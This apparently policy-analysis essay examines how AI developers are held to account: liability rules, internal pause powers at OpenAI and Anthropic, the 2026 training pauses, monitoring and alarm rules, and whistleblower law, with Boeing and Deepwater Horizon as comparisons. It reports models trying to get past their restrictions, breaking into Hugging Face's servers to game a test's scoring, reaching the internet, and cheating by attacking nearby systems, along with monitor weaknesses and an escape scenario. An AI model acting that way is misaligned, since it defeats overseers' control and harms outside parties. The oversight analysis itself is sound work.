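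A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, much as insolvent American savings institutions did in the 1980s.

Compulsory insurance would make some of the money available in advance. In the United States, each nuclear power site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a second fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI, with capped strict liability that falls only on the developer. The cap lets insurers calculate the most they could lose, but somebody else, probably the taxpayer, has to cover any damage above it.

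Insurers also have a reason to check on the developer, since they pay when it is careless. But they need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of what the Tumbler Ridge families plan to demand. If no insurer would offer the required amount, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless the state provided the cover.

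### A strict-liability bill and the new EU directive

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could sue, individually or as a group, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

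The bill addresses several obstacles that victims face. Contracts could not force them into arbitration, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe the model caused in the next five years. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance, even though the disasters it covers could bankrupt them.

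The high threshold excludes most of the people now suing. The bill adds up all the deaths that one developer's models cause within 12 months, but a family suing over a single suicide would still have to prove at least 99 other deaths, mostly from records the developer holds.

The EU has chosen a lower threshold. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Contracts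 cannot exclude this liability.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The defence may matter for AI because developers often say that nobody can fully predict what a new model will do.

American legislators disagree about whether to make AI developers easier to sue. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from suits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions could owe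 nothing to the families of 100 people killed by its ordinary carelessness. OpenAI backed the bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for risking harm too large to compensate. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes some of them ill. Their injuries are easy to compensate, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and the outcome could have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out his conclusion that the developer should also pay for the risk of catastrophe it took.

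Let q be the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, L the cost of that catastrophe, and r the chance that the release causes a smaller incident and a successful lawsuit. For the developer to bear the full expected cost, the punitive award in the smaller case has to be

q × L / r.

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 in 100 chance of an incident that costs its victims $10 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, so the punitive award has to be $10 billion, or 1,000 times the compensation.

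American courts would probably not allow this at present. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss, but that case was about oil and gas rights. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts have no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened, and that they normally require malice or recklessness.

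Juries would also have to estimate q, and experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In a reply to critics published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that liability works without prior agreement on the size of the risk, because it responds to actual injuries. That is true of ordinary compensation, but his punitive damages depend on q. He also concedes that punitive damages would not deter a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller warning incidents.

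### Incidents with no injured plaintiff

In most of the loss-of-control incidents disclosed in 2026, nobody was physically hurt. The State Department processed none of the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed. Hugging Face had to clean up its servers, but its losses were mainly financial, and negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. People who were only put at risk have an even weaker claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm is not enough to win damages in federal court.

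The table applies each rule to the shooting and to the break-in, as if it had been in force at the time and place.

| Rule | Tumbler Ridge shooting | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, but the court has not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn | Doubtful, because the loss was mainly financial |
| EU directive | Possible if ChatGPT was defective | No, because Hugging Face is a company |
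| Future of Life Institute's bill | No, unless OpenAI's models caused at least 100 deaths in 12 months | Probably not, unless the break-in significantly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Weil's punitive damages | Uncertain, because the link to a larger catastrophe is weak | A good fit, but only if Hugging Face sued and won |

Rules on defective products also tend not to cover escapes during testing, because the developer has not yet sold the model. Even a victim with a good claim may choose not to sue. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and a company may value keeping a customer more than recovering the cost of replacing some credentials. The state can act without an injured plaintiff, as California did when it sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, but then the sanction again depends on an official's decision.

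### Does strict liability deter useful work and reporting?

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds software flaws is worth $10 billion to the public, earns its developer $1 billion, and helps criminals do $2 billion of damage. Society gains $8 billion from the release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. Under negligence, a court can consider the public benefit when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

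Like a heavy fine, strict liability could discourage developers from looking for evidence of harm, because that evidence would be enough for a victim to win. It might even favour publishing a model's weights, the riskier way to release it, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers has logs that could connect it to a cyberattack, while one that publishes the weights usually does not.

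Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He also argues that some dangerous model behaviour is impossible to predict or prevent with current science, so a court applying negligence could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that a jury could find the decision to release such a model careless in itself. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was unpredictable.

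The argument about lost benefits is strongest for everyday harms from widely useful models, which the Future of Life Institute's bill leaves to existing law. For catastrophes, a more serious weakness is that developers could not pay the damages, which also limits how much negligence liability deters them. The argument about reporting applies to both rules. Negligence also gives developers a reason to avoid keeping records, because evidence that managers ignored an internal warning can persuade a jury to add punitive damages.

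Ramakrishnan therefore suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or that did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for that failure. This would work like a penalty for concealing an incident, but the victim would bring the case. He doubts any of these changes would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

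## Stopping one's own model: enforcement by the developer's staff

The developer's own staff can stop a dangerous model soonest. An engineer with the right permissions can end a training run in minutes, while a court can't act until someone sues and a regulator needs a report first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on their own models without an order from any authority, acting under safety policies that they had written and could change.

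### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, creates a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive or someone he designates appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster".

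The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. It can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, but he left that September.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure its commercial arm, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. In return for not objecting, they required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. On safety and security questions,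 the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

These terms allow the committee to act but do not require it to. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI published four posts about the pauses it made up to August 2026, and none names the person or committee that ordered a pause.

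Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees the policy. Both answer to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors. At Google DeepMind, councils of Google employees review the safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's framework gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule these councils.

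| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Main limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Models "must" have sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, most of whose members the Trust can elect | No promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors |
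| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's management | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

### Where OpenAI's rules say "must"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades a model's dangerous abilities as High or Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release. A model rated Critical must also have safeguards during development.

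Another clause comes close to a mandatory shutdown. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the clause appears in a table of "guidelines", and OpenAI itself writes the standard they would have to meet.

The clause was first tested on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. The company introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development, as its framework required, though the framework uses the word "halt".

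OpenAI did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, so it could defend the narrower pause by arguing that the trigger had not occurred on 7 August. It could also argue that the new controls were the Critical standard, which would have ended the halt as soon as it began. But OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it was still promising to do so. No outside body is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

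The halt clause may also have little legal force. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but OpenAI has named a different document for that purpose, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. This framework covers mainly models the company has released. It rules out deployment if the remaining risk is too high, and says a model within acceptable limits "may be approved for continued development". It contains no instruction to halt training. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

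A developer that broke the halt clause might therefore not break SB 53. The Attorney General could answer that the newer document describes the two frameworks as working together and refers readers to the older one to learn who makes decisions. He could also use consumer law, as he did in November, because a company that publicly promises to stop and then continues may have misled its customers. That risk gives a company's lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may" in the next version.

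### Changing the promise before it binds

Safety frameworks have the same commitment problem as a government that promises not to defend houses on a flood plain. A promise to stop is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, but once the model exists, stopping may cost billions, and the people who made the promise can usually change it.

Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause training on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety measures could handle. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals continued. On this argument, if only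 careful developers pause, careless ones will build the most powerful models. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

The argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company hoped at the time that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules. Because the pledge depended on that, it protected the public less than its wording suggested.

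OpenAI's exception, written in advance, lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival has already raised the danger to the world, so OpenAI's own precautions prevent less harm. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

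The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be slightly better than those of its least careful competitor. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards score 90 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could lower its score to 41 and still meet this condition. The condition about overall risk might stop it well before that, but OpenAI would also judge whether that condition is met.

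Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a broader exception. The company said that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus tied their promises to their competitors' behaviour, so each company that relaxes its rules gives the others a reason to relax theirs.

Developers face few procedural obstacles to changing their frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides whether to adopt it. Under OpenAI's SB 53 document, staff present important changes to the board's committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The company then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, the same period SB 53 allows. A developer could lawfully remove a promise the day before it would apply and tell the public a month later.

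Some critics thought OpenAI's promises were weak even without an amendment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. It also praised the new version for covering the risk that a model might misbehave while only the company's own staff were using it, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents.

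### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the known cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own work in 2026 over safety or security. Much of the training involved was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company and date | Cause | What stopped | Length | Terms of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Model built for long tasks kept trying to get past its restrictions | Internal use of that model | Not stated | New monitoring, then limited access after OpenAI's own tests |
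| OpenAI, late July | Hugging Face attack | Frontier models in research systems that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by project | OpenAI cleared each project separately |
| OpenAI, July to August | Hugging Face attack, then concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Same | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
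| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra might be at the Critical level | Work on Astra below the new security standard | Varied, with some small runs still on hold on 1 September | Meeting the new standard |
| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins and security concerns | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's own decision |
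| OpenAI, 20 September | Research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, and no internet access during training |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | None announced |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to a long-running model after seeing unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They built new tests from these failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When they replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. This is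 limited evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of failure, because the replay covered only a few known ones.

Some news reports made the summer pause sound broader than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had paused new model training for two weeks, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models "intended for deployment". The pause would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face hacking, which OpenAI deactivated separately.

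OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. The company released the model two days later with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out a Critical rating.

The September pause was shorter but broader. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found some and reached the internet, the company acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses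 and resumed on 1 October. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, a weaker assurance than saying no route existed.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

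Less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because of internal test results. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed the release of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### Would catching an escape make a developer stop?

In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, published an essay called *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He doubted that it would. He imagined a company whose model is capable enough to do most of its research, and whose staff catch the model trying to escape. Some staff want to shut it down, but their colleagues reply that models do strange things all the time, that one incident proves little about the model's goals, and that a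 competitor is only months behind. Shlegeris thought the company might well patch the problem and keep using the model.

OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face attack fits this prediction. Its staff saw a series of warning signs from late May onwards, but either let the tests continue or soon resumed them.

OpenAI's record after 20 July is more mixed. It slowed down, at what it called "great cost", and permanently shut off the research model. It did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, and it released a more capable model 45 days after discovering its own role. OpenAI argued that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, withdrawing Sol from customers would have achieved little, because the danger came from testing it without those safeguards.

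The attack is an imperfect test of the essay's argument. METR concluded that the agents acted mainly to learn how their test was scored, while Shlegeris worried about a model working against its developer. The victim had also already told the public about the attack, and a company that catches an escape in private faces much less pressure to act.

The case of the long-running model is closer to his scenario, since OpenAI's staff caught that model themselves during internal use. They took it out of use, then brought it back with better monitoring. In September, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days because one model had limited access to the internet, a much stronger response than it gave to the warnings of May and June. By then OpenAI was under investigation and in the news every week, so outside pressure may explain the change as much as a new attitude among its staff.

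Shlegeris was therefore too pessimistic if he was asking whether a developer would slow down at all. His doubts about whether it would stay stopped look better founded, because OpenAI resumed most of the work within weeks. The main exceptions were one research model and one unreleased product. The essay also concerned models more powerful than those of 2026, and developers would be more tempted to carry on with those.

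### How fast they stopped and who checked the restart

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can act faster than the state. In August OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be at the Critical level. California sued over the Hugging Face attack four months after it ended. Even the export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, the quickest government action of the year, came three days after the model's release.

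By stopping, the companies also gave up more than they needed to for good publicity alone. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and withheld a finished product while rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. It estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

But OpenAI could act only on what it noticed, and before the attack it had chosen to monitor mainly the work it considered most dangerous, not every run in which models used tools. KPBS reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, so its fast response in late July is less impressive than it seems.

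In each case the company also chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to resume. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave it and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of very hard tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This was a substantive test, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and stood to gain from the result. A developer in that position can be honest and still stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

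### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's changes included a rule for responding to alarms. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are "expected to pause the activity", in OpenAI's words. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, puts the duty more firmly, writing that the procedures call for the teams to pause the run immediately.

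The rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff had traced an alarm to a real test, and someone would have had to argue for stopping the run. Under the new rule, if the system had given that alarm its highest priority, the run would have stopped unless the staff could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity, so a pause should come within about an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours.

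People still have discretion over how sensitive the monitors are and whether to treat an alarm as false. OpenAI made its first monitor for the long-running model deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt work less often. When that monitor pauses a session, the employee using the model, who usually wants the task finished, can inspect the session and choose to continue if the alarm seems false. Prosecutors who could not bargain away a gun charge could still decide that the evidence for it was weak, and a monitored company can reduce its pauses in a similar way.

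OpenAI could make such changes visible by publishing how many top-priority alarms its system raises, how many staff clear within 30 minutes, and how many later turn out to have been real. A rise in the share of cleared alarms just before a major release would be a warning sign, but not proof of bad faith, because the monitors might have improved.

### The person who has to decide

An employee who stops a training run bears a financial cost that the public does not see, because much of the pay at frontier developers comes as shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer holds $3 million in shares and that stopping the run would delay a release and reduce the share price by 2%. She would lose $60,000, and her colleagues' shares would also lose 2% of their value. If the run continues and goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

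An engineer who stops a run is also more likely to be blamed than credited. If one serious alarm in ten is real, an engineer who always stops the run will be wrong nine times in ten, and everyone whose work she interrupted will know it. When she is right, the harm does not happen, so she may have little evidence that the stop was needed. A rule that requires a pause helps her because she can say she had no choice.

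Staff are more likely to hesitate when they face a deadline. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges more broadly in his complaint that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

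Directors with full legal authority to overrule a chief executive may be unable to use it if staff and investors refuse to go along. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and was not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react to a clear danger.

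Competition affects everyone in the chain. An employee who believes that a rival will release a similar model next month can tell herself that stopping protects nobody. The companies' own frameworks contain the same reasoning, and it is sometimes correct. It is wrong for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own test caused the harm and stopping the test would have prevented it.

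### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees who lack the authority to stop a model can raise concerns with someone who has it. Under the OpenAI framework, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations internally. For years, however, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed it. California now alleges that the company still discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

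SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

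The remaining gaps would have mattered in June 2026. The special protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. An on-call responder probably qualifies, but a contractor or a programmer on another team does not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Unauthorised activity inside one company would have been hard to describe in those terms.

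An older California law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, such as illegal access to another company's computers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. In the United States, a federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and let them report dangers that break no existing law.

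SB 53's whistleblower section protects people who disclose a danger. It does not mention an engineer who stops a run on her own authority and loses her job for the delay after the alarm proves false. A legislature that wants staff to halt dangerous work could also protect the decision to stop, if the engineer had reasonable grounds for it at the time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's September pause was still in effect, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

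The accord could help employees by giving them a committee above the chief executive to approach, especially at companies that had none. It could also make ignoring them more embarrassing, since the company's leader signed a public promise. But no government can fine a company simply for breaking the accord, and its reported terms include no duty to stop a model after a specified event. OpenAI already had a board committee with power over releases when its staff let the test run continue on 27 June.

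## Employees and contractors who check their paymaster: aircraft, oil rigs and auditors

An employee who shuts down a model acts for the company, so its managers can overrule the decision. A legislature could strengthen employees' position by making some of them answer to the state. Under this arrangement, known as delegated enforcement, a regulated company's employees or paid contractors check its compliance for the government. They know the product better than most officials, but depend on the company for their pay, promotion or next contract.

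### Boeing employees who approve Boeing's aircraft

The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, must certify every new American aircraft design. It has too few staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the work. Since 2005 it has been able to give a unit inside a manufacturer the authority to do this work. At Boeing, the unit's members, called authorised representatives, check designs and aircraft against the FAA's rules while on Boeing's payroll.

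The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how Boeing employees checked their own employer before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In both crashes, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing engineers had asked in June 2016 whether pilots would have trouble with repeated activation, but their colleagues largely dismissed the concern or did not adequately address it.

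One authorised representative raised concerns about the aircraft inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee found several cases in which representatives kept important safety information from the agency because no rule required them to share it.

A whistleblower also gave the committee the results of a survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016, while it was seeking certification for the 737 MAX. More than 520 members of the unit took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those reported experiencing it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

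Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing the procedure does not protect an employee whose manager resents them for using it. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how many employees gave in to pressure and approved something they should have refused.

Representatives who resisted could not count on the FAA's support. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 54% said the agency did not delegate work to industry appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence was affecting safety.

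The FAA was also slow to use a penalty it had already negotiated. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement investigations by paying $12 million and promising improvements. It agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it fell short. The investigations had found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. By June 2019 Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not demanded any of the extra money.

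The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020). In February 2021, after both aircraft had crashed, Boeing agreed to pay $5.4 million of the $24 million, and about $1.2 million to settle two other cases that included allegations of such pressure.

Employees outside the unit had even less power. On 9 June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, emailed the head of the programme to recommend pausing production. He wrote that exhausted workers were making mistakes and skipping procedures to keep to the schedule. At a meeting five weeks later, he said the military would stop in such conditions. By his account, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization."

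Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early that August. The company did not slow the line until April 2019, after the second crash. His case shows how Boeing treated a request to stop. It does not show that stopping would have saved the passengers, because the committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

### The 2020 reform and the arrangement since

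In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer of large airliners appoints to the unit that does certification work on the FAA's behalf, and it assigns FAA staff to advise them. Unit members may speak to the FAA directly, and it is illegal for a supervisor to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which Boeing had failed to do fully for MCAS.

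The act required a panel of experts to review how the system was working. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to choose whom to lay off temporarily.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. It alleged that a representative had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had pressed the representative to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the reform, but this time the FAA at least learned of the pressure.

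The FAA has kept the delegation system, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It had taken back the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to share that work again, with Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The agency can now compare their findings, and it would have a reason to look more closely if Boeing's representatives found far fewer faults.

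### Oil rigs: when everyone may stop the job

Many oil companies have given every worker the power Pierson lacked. Under "stop-work authority", anyone on a rig, including a contractor's most junior employee, may halt a job that looks unsafe. BP and Transocean both had such policies on the Deepwater Horizon, which Transocean owned and BP had hired to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico.

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again. The pressure on the drill pipe kept rising, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, and they should have concluded that the well was leaking. But a second pipe showed no pressure, and some of the crew attributed the first reading to a harmless effect of the heavy fluid in the well. BP's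 supervisors accepted the test, and work continued. The well blew out less than two hours later, and the explosion killed 11 people.

A federal investigation concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the blowout. The workers had reasons to carry on. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey of the crew the month before the blowout, nearly half said some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

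Stop-work authority helps a worker who believes a job is dangerous, but the crew had talked themselves into believing the well was safe, so fear may not have been the main problem that evening. They had no federal rule or written industry standard for interpreting the test. A rule that forbade them to continue until both pipes showed no pressure would have left less room for a mistaken explanation. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms follows a similar principle.

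Since 2013, federal rules have required offshore operators to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal when there is an imminent risk or danger. The person with ultimate authority on the rig decides when work may resume and must record the decision in writing. An AI developer could easily require the same written record, which investigators could use if someone restarted a run too soon.

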